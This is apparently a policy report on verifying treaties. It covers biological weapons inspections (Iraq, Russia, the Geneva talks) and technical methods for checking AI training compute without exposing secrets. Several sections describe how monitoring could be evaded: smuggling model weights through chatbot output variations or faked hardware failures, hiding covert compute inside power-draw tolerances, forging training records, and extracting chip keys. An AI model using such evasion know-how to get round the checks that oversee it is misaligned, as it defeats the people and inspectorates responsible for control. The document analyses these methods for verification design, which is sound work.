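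The government said the work was defensive and legal, though some arms control lawyers disagreed about the bomblet. The Nevada plant showed how easily a real weapons plant might escape notice, as the protocol's opponents had said. But the disclosures also helped the protocol's supporters, because other governments could hardly be sure that such projects were defensive if nobody had to declare them.

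### What trial inspections found

Several governments ran trials to see whether sites could be inspected without exposing confidential information. Britain carried out practice inspections at pharmaceutical sites in the early 1990s. Canada and the Netherlands held one at a large vaccine plant, and Britain and Brazil later jointly tested a routine visit. Other European countries and Australia also ran trials.

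The organisers generally reported that hosts could protect their trade secrets and still give visitors a good understanding of the site. Much of the useful evidence came from talking to staff and checking whether the equipment and records fitted the plant's stated purpose. A team can see that a plant has the filling lines, cold stores and animal houses of a vaccine manufacturer without learning the vaccine's recipe. Sampling, the technique that worried companies most, was often unnecessary for a routine visit.

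These results are good evidence about whether inspections can protect confidential information, but poor evidence about whether they can detect violations. The hosts were honest companies that had volunteered, and none of the trials put inspectors in a plant where skilled officials were hiding a weapons programme. Most of the visitors came from friendly governments, and none had a strong incentive to steal anything, so the trials may have understated the risk from a hostile team.

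### Managed access at chemical sites

Managed access means inspection rules that let a host shield unrelated secrets while still answering the question of compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention spells out how this works in a challenge inspection. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment or displays;
- log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present;
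- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only some members of the team to a sensitive area.

A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. If it will not open a storeroom, for example, it might let them check that the door is too narrow for the container they are looking for.

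Inspectors can also limit what their instruments reveal. A mass spectrometer, which identifies chemicals by the weight of their molecules and fragments, could reveal everything in a sample. The OPCW can set the instrument's software to report only chemicals on the inspectorate's list, so the company's other products stay hidden. Biological inspectors could similarly test for the DNA of particular pathogens and destroy the sample on site. That would protect a company's production organism but would miss any pathogen they didn't test for.

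Timing is a bigger problem for biology. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge team arrives in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site. Five days is too short to dismantle a chemical weapons factory and remove every trace of it, but may be long enough to sterilise a small laboratory and rewrite its records. Meanwhile, the inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site, but may not search people or their private cars. This protects employees' privacy, but would also let someone leave with the starter culture in a pocket.

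No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years. A government that asks for one may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If its information is out of date and the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim to have been cleared. The accused government may also demand an inspection in return, and the Convention's Executive Council can penalise a request it considers abusive. Members have preferred to raise their doubts in private, and in Syria the OPCW relied mostly on special fact-finding missions.

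The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some violations, but each year without one makes the threat less believable. The OPCW's thousands of routine inspections have shown that companies can tolerate foreign inspectors, in the United States with the protection of the warrants that Congress required. A biological treaty that relied only on investigations after an accusation, as American governments have preferred, would depend on a kind of inspection that the OPCW has never carried out.

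### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave a special commission, UNSCOM, the right to inspect any site in Iraq without delay. Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme and admitted only to some defensive research. Inspectors visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, that same year. Iraq said the plant made animal feed, and the inspectors could not disprove it.

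They made progress by investigating Iraq's supply of growth medium, the nutrient mixture the plant would have needed to grow bacteria. UNSCOM used information from governments and suppliers to establish that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals to diagnose infections. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the order would have lasted them about 195 years, and the medium keeps for only about five. It had also come in large drums, while hospitals buy small packs because an opened pack soon spoils.

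Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of bacterial growth medium. In April 1995 UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, told the Security Council that the only reasonable explanation was a weapons programme, and on 1 July Iraq admitted producing anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin at its Al Hakam plant. The next month Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq admitted only after he defected that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

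The inspectors had found a way to apply material accounting to biology. A culture needs growth medium to multiply, and Iraq had bought its medium abroad from a few companies that kept records. The method worked because Iraq wanted an arsenal, which required a lot of medium, and had little biotechnology industry that could have accounted for the purchases. A country that made its own medium for a large vaccine industry could hide the same 17 tonnes in its normal production, and someone preparing a single release of a contagious virus would not need that much.

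The same accounts later misled people. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological agents in 1991, but it could not prove how much it had made or destroyed. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British leaders cited this gap as a reason to suspect hidden anthrax, but investigators later found no stocks. An unexplained purchase can show that a government lied about its past work without showing that it still has a weapon.

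### The visits to Russia

The United States and Britain tried to resolve their suspicions of Russia by agreement rather than compulsion. Western experts toured the sites of the Soviet organisation Biopreparat in January 1991, and that December a Soviet delegation visited American sites, including the former weapons centre at Fort Detrick. Ken Alibek, who was on the Soviet team, later wrote that the team found no evidence of an active American weapons programme and that officials in Moscow wanted it to report the opposite.

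In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia signed a joint statement in Moscow. They agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site, with unrestricted access, samples, interviews and recordings, as long as commercial secrets were respected. Visits to military sites were to follow on a reciprocal basis. On paper, this went further than anything the negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention protocol later attempted.

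American and British teams visited civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including private drug plants. The visits left the Western governments with unanswered questions about the Russian sites. Talks on military sites then stalled because the three countries could not agree on reciprocal terms, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. Western inspectors never entered the Russian army's biological laboratories. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, which is sharply critical of Russia, says that Moscow has never properly declared the end of the Soviet biological weapons programme and that President Vladimir Putin has returned to denying it existed.

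| | Iraq, 1991–1998 | Russia, 1991–mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Order of the UN Security Council after a war | Voluntary agreement |
| Pressure to comply | Sanctions and the threat of force | Relations with the West |
| Reciprocal visits | None | Required |
| Military sites | Open in principle, though Iraq obstructed | Closed |
| Outside records | Suppliers' sales figures | Mainly defectors and intelligence |
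| Result | Iraq admitted the programme | The main questions stayed open |

The British microbiologist David Kelly took part in the inspections in both Iraq and Russia, so a lack of expertise does not explain the different results. UNSCOM had years to return to the same questions, and Iraq could not demand to inspect anyone else. Russia could demand inspections in return, which raised the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors will learn more than whether a state is complying. Nobody is likely to impose Iraq's terms on a nuclear-armed state, so the Russian case is the better guide to a treaty among great powers.

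### The talks in Geneva

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention avoided negotiating on verification for two decades after 2001. In 2021 the United States proposed a working group on measures that could increase confidence in compliance, according to CBW Events. Arms Control Today (2024) lists among the events that brought members back to the subject Russia's 2022 accusations that the United States and Ukraine were developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. When Russia asked the Security Council for an investigation, only China voted with it. The convention had no inspectors to examine the laboratories and report to everyone, so verification could also have helped the accused countries.

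In December 2022 the members created a working group on strengthening the convention. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair has since revised several times, recommends another working group, open to all members, to develop compliance and verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". The draft contains no inspection system, but the new group would consider declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations and perhaps a permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference due in 2032, unless members called a special conference earlier. Meanwhile, the convention's support office in Geneva would grow from four people to seven.

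The working group held its ninth session on 17–21 August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegates reopening paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. On the first day the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, sent everyone home early to think about whether they wanted to be serious. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed formally or informally to 93.5% of the text, up from about half the previous December.

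The percentage is a poor measure of how close delegates are to agreement. They have accepted each paragraph on condition that they agree on the whole report, so none of it binds them if the rest fails. The group also works by consensus, so any country can block the result. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, though the United States held out on several points in August.

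One dispute is over the words "legally-binding", which the United States questioned in its comments on the verification section. A binding rule would require every member to admit inspectors or submit reports. Countries can ignore a voluntary rule, and many already fail to submit their annual reports. In 2023 the United States had itself suggested considering whether to make some of those reports compulsory. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on nearly all the points the future group would discuss, though accepting binding rules would be much harder.

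Technology transfer is an older and more bitter dispute. Article X of the convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each country decides for itself what this duty requires. Importing countries want a way to challenge refused sales, while exporters insist on their right to refuse any that might help a weapons programme. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls remained deeply contested after the August session.

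The two disputes are connected, because a country that accepts inspectors will want something in return. Many developing countries would most want access to biotechnology. But easier trade in fermenters and pathogens would also spread the means of making weapons, so exporters would have more to verify.

The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, followed by the annual meeting of members on 14–16 December and a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process could implode without an agreement. Some delegates have begun to ask whether another forum might work better. CBW Events suggests that the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession. Under that treaty, members could strengthen investigations of attacks without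 settling the argument over Article X, but they would probably have to give up on checking laboratories before an attack.

Even with a success in December, inspections would be many years away, and by then there may be more to inspect. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and equipment, as well as threats that AI makes possible.

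### The American proposal for AI-based verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise because the US government had resisted routine verification for 24 years. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by a veteran observer of the convention, reported that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject and that the White House had published no plan.

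In October the United States (2025) told a UN committee that it wanted a "suite" of modern tools, especially AI, for enforcement, verification and implementation. In December Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke at an event in Geneva. The flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a discussion topic. According to The Trench, DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks and attacks early, and improve DNA screening. On verification itself, he called for new thinking but did not mention AI in that context.

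The United States and Germany held another event during the August 2026 session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, said it covered practical near-term uses of AI, with further uses to follow once the models had matured further and useful data was more available. None of these official statements specifies what information the system would receive, who would run it, how accurate it would have to be, or what would happen after it raised an alarm.

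The uses officials have mentioned would need data from very different owners. The table shows what each use would involve and includes a laboratory tool that researchers are already developing.

| Information | Who holds it | What AI might do | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reports under the convention | Governments | Find gaps and contradictions | Little that governments have not chosen to share |
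| Purchases of equipment and supplies | Manufacturers, shippers and customs offices | Spot unusual orders | Companies' plans |
| DNA orders | Suppliers | Recognise dangerous sequences | Research secrets |
| Outbreak records and patients' samples | Hospitals and health agencies | Notice an unnatural pattern | People's medical details |
| "Fingerprints" of bacterial strains | Companies and laboratories | Detect that someone has swapped one strain for another | Production organisms |

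Checking countries' own reports is the easiest use of AI to accept. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) suggests that AI could flag inconsistencies within a country's reports, and that a shared digital ledger could record when officials created or changed them. This would improve the reports, but it would not reveal whether a government had left out a secret laboratory.

Strain fingerprints would be closer to real verification. UNIDIR (2026) describes a model that detects when a strain differs from the expected one, which could mean that someone has swapped in a strain that produces a harmful agent. An inspector using it might learn what is in a fermenter without taking the organism away. But the company would first have to supply a reliable fingerprint for comparison, and the inspector would still need access to the building.

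Any system searching for hidden weapons programmes would also lack examples to learn from. Outsiders know of only a handful of state programmes, most of them decades old, and they learned of several from defectors or after the state lost a war. Developers could train a model on simulated programmes, but they would not know whether a real violator would behave like the simulated ones. According to The Trench, American officials at the December event sidestepped a question about how they would ensure the system worked.

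Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, though it could help them collect and compare information. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urges members to spend less time analysing Trump's proposal and to use the political opening. His advice makes sense while the proposal remains vague, because other governments can still shape it. But the opening will do little for verification unless somebody uses it to secure a right to see information that governments now withhold.

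### How much assurance each level of access could buy

*Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, proposes grading countries on a scale instead of declaring them compliant or not. An assessment body would combine their annual reports with public information, their reports to the World Health Organization and on-site checks. A country that lacked trained staff or good laws would get a middling grade and technical help. This treats poor countries fairly, but a violator could easily go unnoticed among the countries with middling grades.

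Past inspections suggest a different kind of rough scale, which compares the access inspectors get with what they are likely to find. The judgements in the table are estimates based on a few cases.

| Access | A large state programme | A small secret laboratory | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' reports and public data | Some chance of a contradiction | Almost no chance | Low, unless health or purchase records are included |
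| Random visits to declared sites | Low to moderate, and the cover story becomes harder to maintain | Very low | Trade secrets, which hosts can mostly protect |
| Investigation of a suspected site under managed access | Moderate to good with an accurate tip | Low, because the host can clean up in days | Sovereignty and military secrets |
| Repeated access to any site, with suppliers' records | High, though it may take years | Uncertain | Most of the host's sovereignty in this field |

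Adding random visits to reports looks like the best value for a treaty. The trials suggest that visits would cost companies little, and officials would mostly meet people who already work in regulated plants. Honest governments could use the visits to support their declarations, while a dishonest one would have to train its staff to lie consistently for years. Visits would not guarantee that no country has biological weapons.

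None of these levels gives much protection against a few people in a rented room, because inspectors would not know which room to visit. DNA screening and domestic policing offer a better chance of stopping them.

Investigators have the most evidence after an attack. Patients, samples and a pathogen's genome are much harder to hide than a laboratory's purpose, and a government that has suffered an attack has good reason to let investigators in. The draft protocol of 2001 and the American proposals of 2023 both provided for such investigations. Some governments might not attack if they expected to be exposed, but the evidence would come too late to protect the first victims.

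## Whether AI computing can be checked without revealing its contents

Inspectors at a vaccine plant can judge whether its fermenters, cold stores and animal houses fit its stated purpose. They cannot judge a data centre this way, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one training a permitted model. The evidence lies in the code, the training data and the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. These are also the operator's most valuable secrets, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inspectors therefore need to learn whether a computation broke the rules without seeing its contents.

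In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system for checking AI training without revealing its contents, and many later proposals build on it. Suppose, for example, that an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a company declares a run half that size on 10,000 H100s, which would take about 58 days at full speed. The inspectorate has to establish that the company carried out the declared run and did not also use its chips for a secret one.

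*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between declared and undeclared work. It describes six kinds of check that could back one another up: security features inside chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence services. The working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

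### Registering the chips

In Shavit's system, governments would monitor chip production lines, and every chip would have a permanent serial number. A directory would record each change of owner, so if chips vanished on the way to a buyer, the last recorded owner would have to explain the loss. Inspectors would later choose some of a company's chips at random, ask to see them, and check their serial numbers. A company that did not want foreign officials in its building could remove any storage that held secrets and send the chips to a neutral site.

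The inspectorate learns from this step how many chips the company owns and where it keeps them, which gives a rough idea of its computing power. It learns nothing about what the chips compute. The directory fails if a company has chips that aren't listed in it, and many of the chips sold before the directory existed would be hard to trace.

Shavit leaves consumer computers out of the system because policing what people run on them would mean surveilling individual citizens, which he considers unacceptable. The registry would therefore have little effect on personal privacy, though it would reveal the makeup of a country's computing industry to foreigners.

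### Committing to a record

In Shavit's design, built-in software records evidence of each chip's work by pausing the chip at random moments, copying the part of the model it holds, and computing a hash of the copy. The company keeps the copy, and the inspectorate can collect the hash. The company also stores a transcript of the training run, which includes the training data in order, the settings, and the full set of weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspectorate only hashes of the transcript. If the company later altered the transcript, the hashes would no longer match.

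Inspectors do not have to examine every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. Suppose that a secret run passes the legal limit and then keeps 4,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips busy for another year. If each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one from the past month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and by the formula for random checks, inspecting 60 chips over the year gives

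1 − (1 − 0.038)^60 ≈ 90%

Snapshots taken before a training run passed the limit would look legal, so Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs of at least twice the permitted size.

Smaller training runs take far more work to catch. Shavit estimated that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million fast chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. The world now has about twice as many frontier chips as he assumed, so roughly twice as many inspectors would be needed. Raising the size limit for runs tenfold would cut the number of inspectors to about a tenth.

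The snapshots could fail in several ways. An owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's security, though Shavit expects most attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice. A chipmaker working with its government could secretly build in a way to turn off the logging. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, which have no model weights to record. Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this work from AI work, so he would exempt some chips from logging, and inspectors could not verify how those chips were used.

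### Fingerprinting the traffic instead

The inspectorate could also record what enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that would sit on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. It would hash all traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectorate. The inspectorate could later pick some hashes and require the company to show, in a secure facility, which declared work produced the matching data. By the random-check formula, 3,200 challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing a company that had misreported one record in a thousand.

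Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in an optical fibre, would give the company a copy of everything the gateway sent to the inspectorate, so the company could confirm that it sent only hashes.

The inspectorate, by contrast, worries that the company will smuggle out the results of secret work inside ordinary traffic. A sender can hide a message in unused parts of a data packet or in the timing of packets. The gateway would therefore overwrite the unused parts with random numbers that both sides had helped generate, and release packets on a fixed schedule.

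Some room for hidden messages would remain. A chatbot's answers vary slightly from one run to the next because of rounding differences in the hardware, so a cheat could choose among the variations to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A cheat could also send messages by faking hardware failures, but this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

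The 40-million figure is a worst case for a cluster that serves customers at full capacity. The cluster in the example only trains, so it needs to send out much less data, and an agreement could cap its traffic. But the gateway would not reveal secret work that stayed inside the building, and it would be useless if someone could carry a disk out. It also exists only as a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

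When the cluster serves the public, the gateway would also affect personal privacy, because the company would have to keep all the data behind the hashes, including customers' conversations with its chatbots, for as long as the agreement required. The inspectorate would never see these conversations, but a court, a hacker or the company's own government might. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the company to delete most records after a short period for challenges.

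### Reading the power meter

Every calculation uses energy, so the inspectorate can use a power meter to check a declared run without relying on the company's software. If the building used much more electricity than the run should have needed, the company may have run something else. The meter reveals total energy use and perhaps some hints about the type of work, but no code or data.

This is difficult because the energy used per calculation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured it on an Nvidia A100, the chip that preceded the H100. One operation took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the precision and values of the numbers. Even assuming the inspectorate could confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

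A cheat can exploit this range. The company does its declared work at the low end, while the inspectorate has to allow for an honest company at the high end. The company can spend the difference on hidden work in a cheaper 8-bit format, which costs about 0.51 picojoules per operation. Each declared operation therefore provides cover for

(2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.1 hidden operations

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, declared work fills 42% of the machine's capacity. Because 8-bit calculations run twice as fast as those in the declared format, the remaining 58% of the time is enough for hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared format over the whole period. Variations in the power that an idle chip draws account for the last part of the energy.

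1.16 is an upper limit, since a real cheater might not manage every saving at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 while using the same energy as honest work, so power readings alone are weak evidence. The upper limit fell to 0.059 when they added other restrictions and assumed that the inspectorate could also rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions.

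If the same 0.059 applied to the 10,000 H100s in the example, the company could hide about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 58 days. That is far below the agreement's limit of 10^26 but above 10^24, the strictest limit in current proposals. The measurements come from one older chip and its built-in energy counter, so nobody yet knows how well a meter on a whole building would perform.

Software may also be able to recognise AI training from its power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research in which classifiers identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The operators in that research were cooperating, and Kimpson and colleagues report that existing classifiers lose accuracy when operators disguise their work.

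### Recomputing a random sample

The hashes would reveal any later change to the company's record, but the record could have been false from the start. The inspectorate tests it by having a trusted computer repeat parts of the training run. The computer loads the weights from one point in the transcript, trains on the next batches of data, and compares the result with the next saved weights. This builds on "proof of learning", a method Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 that lets developers prove they trained a model.

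If the company saves its weights once an hour, the 58-day run has about 1,400 segments. Repeating 60 of them would take about 4% as much computing as the run. The chance of catching a false record depends on how much of it is false.

| False segments | Chance that 60 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 70 (5%) | About 95% |
| 14 (1%) | About 45% |
| 1 | About 4% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 14 false segments, the trusted computer would have to repeat about 270 segments, or 19% of the run. Shavit considers an overhead of 1% much easier to impose than one of 20%. Random recomputation therefore works well for catching a company that invented most of its record to hide another run, but less well for catching one that slipped forbidden data into a single hour of training.

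The calculation assumes that the computer detects every false segment it reruns. Two honest runs of the same training gradually diverge because of rounding differences in the hardware, so the check has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a forger can try to keep a fake within that tolerance. Researchers have defeated the original version of proof of learning. Shavit's version is harder to secure, because the forger has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a fake than on the original run. He left a provably secure method as an open problem, and in April 2026 Ansari still rated such methods as needing basic research.

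The inspectorate could keep some tests secret, so that a forger would not know what to prepare for. It could also require the company to commit to its data and settings before the run began. Committing in advance is harder in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data does not exist until the run is under way. Cankaya and colleagues point to software that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026, which makes a model's calculations exactly repeatable with supposedly little loss of speed. If it works as well for training, the inspectorate would need to tolerate much less error.

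The recomputation must happen somewhere both sides trust. Shavit proposed a small cluster with no outside connection. The company would bring its transcript there, the cluster would check that it matched the earlier hashes, and only the result would leave. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes a data centre that the parties have verified together. Such a facility would temporarily hold parts of every member's most valuable models, so one compromised chip or guard could do more damage than an inspector walking through a company's building.

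Another possibility is an enclave, a protected area inside an ordinary chip that even the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. As *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains, the manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses that number to sign a report on which software it has loaded. Each party can check the signature before handing over any data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a procedure that repeats one block of training inside an enclave and returns only "pass" or "fail".

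An enclave's signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the enclave, and the leading manufacturers are American. Enclaves have also had serious flaws. Ansari lists several attacks on Intel's version and notes that the H100's version did not yet cover work spread across many chips, which frontier training requires.

### How much a verdict reveals

In the full system, the inspectorate receives a verdict of "pass" or "fail" on each segment. Each verdict contains at most one bit of information, so 60 verdicts contain at most 60 bits. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could reconstruct it from the verdicts.

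An inspectorate might want to ask broader questions, such as whether the company's code includes a required safety test. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes letting an AI model inside an enclave read the code and answer such questions. Limiting the number of questions would keep the information leaked to about 80 bits per session. However, the most private version can use only small models, and a version with a more capable model would have to show parts of the data to the company that runs that model.

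A few bits of information can still matter if the question is well chosen. If a rival navy asked whether a model was trained on submarine recordings, it would learn something valuable from a single "yes". The agreement therefore has to fix the permitted questions in advance. Even then, a rival could combine years of answers with satellite pictures and job advertisements, as Daley warns.

Checking compliance with a rule also doesn't show whether the rule was sensible. Baker and colleagues stress that an inspectorate might correctly confirm that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP even though the resulting model was dangerous. Detecting the danger would require testing the model itself, and methods for doing so are still immature.

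### Proof without a trusted computer

In principle, the company could prove its claims with a zero-knowledge proof instead of bringing its records to a shared facility. This cryptographic method shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that a red ball and a green ball are different colours. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or leaves them as they are. He then shows them again, and Anna says whether he swapped them.

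If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Cryptographers can do something similar with a computation. The company publishes a commitment to its weights and data, then proves that a particular result follows from them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three kinds of system that use this technique. The first proves that a particular model gave a particular answer. The second proves every step of training, usually for fine-tuning, in which a developer changes a small part of a finished model. The third proves one property of the training, for example that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by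 an auditor.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof, because the software must translate each calculation into equations that a verifier can test. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A single chip can do the pass itself in less than a second. If proving training also took 900 times as long as the training itself, proving the company's 58-day run would take more than 140 years on the same chips. Newer systems are faster, but *OVIG* (2026), which proposes auditing by recomputation instead, describes such proofs as computationally demanding and difficult to use for large-scale training.

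Methods that require less computation tend to reveal some of the data or prove less about it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the verifier open only a few randomly chosen entries in a committed record of the computation. This saves most of the work, but the verifier sees those entries, and the paper leaves hiding them to later research. The property proofs in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* require an amount of computation that does not grow with the length of training, but they do not show how the company trained the model.

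Some questions also cannot be answered by mathematics alone. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers cases in which checking an AI's output requires a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test, and cites earlier work showing limits on how quick a reliable check can be in such cases. Whether a model could help someone make a weapon is probably a question of this kind.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the declared run took place, but not that the company's other chips were idle. Monitoring would therefore still require the chip registry and the power meter, even if the proof took little computation.

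### Inspectors soon or special hardware later

Governments could start with much simpler methods. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, thinks that inspectors could begin visiting data centres almost at once. In MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification, they count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, could also report how much each customer used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the calculation:

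FLOP = peak speed × share of peak used × active seconds × number of chips

At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 58 days. Auditors could compare this estimate with the bills and usage records that cloud companies already keep, so the method needs no new equipment. But a customer could hide a large run by dividing it among several companies, unless the companies shared information.

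These methods reveal more than hashes and verdicts do. An inspector inside the building learns its layout, equipment and security arrangements. An auditor of cloud records learns which firms are using a lot of computing, which may show that one is about to release a new model. Staff interviews can expose legitimate research as well as secret projects, and Baker and colleagues warn that better lie detectors could be abused.

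The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes extensive low-technology checks. While inspectors wait to enter a site for a challenge inspection, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow searches of people. The draft would also cancel contract terms, such as non-disclosure clauses, that stop staff from reporting violations. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors, who could share only information relevant to the agreement.

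Special hardware would intrude less but take years to develop and deploy. One proposal that Ansari reviews would scatter up to 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, using less than 1% of the area of a chip like the H100. Each circuit would count the chip's work against an allowance and stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. Another proposal would put the AI chip and a supervising processor in a sealed case that destroyed its secret keys if anyone opened it. Neither proposal has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips were in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

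Harack and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They judge that states could not verify detailed rules for data centres today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They assume that algorithms improve quickly, that developers can spread training over many small sites, and that armed forces use the same technology for secret work. Adding devices to existing data centres could make verification possible sooner. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could retrofit quickly, though it is a working paper meant to find out how far researchers agree.

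### Location checks and the dispute over Nvidia's chips

A chip's response time can help prove where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs an answer with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

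The check reveals the chip's approximate location but nothing about what the chip is computing. It fails if a smuggler extracts the secret key and puts it in another device near the server. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could do this with current chips.

American politicians took up location checks as a way to enforce export controls. In May 2025 members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. As introduced, the bill gave exporters 180 days to equip controlled chips with location checks and required them to report chips that were not where they were supposed to be. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring such checks.

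On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks, citing American calls to track chips and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate them and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer argued that hackers could also exploit a built-in off-switch. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

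China's complaint was more about sovereignty and security than about the secrecy of any particular computation. A country that relies on foreign chips has reason to fear a mechanism that its rival controls, even if the mechanism only reports a location, and more reason if it can also turn the chip off. Ansari calls the objection to remote shutdown mainly political, because remote shutdown would give whoever controlled it great power over other states. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a power.

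A treaty could also give both countries the same rights, which American export controls do not. Publishing chip designs would let each side look for backdoors but would not prove that a factory had followed the design. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway partly avoids this problem, because each side supplies its own processors and can watch what the other's devices send. For the same reason, the United States might prefer a gateway to security features in Chinese chips.

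### What exists today

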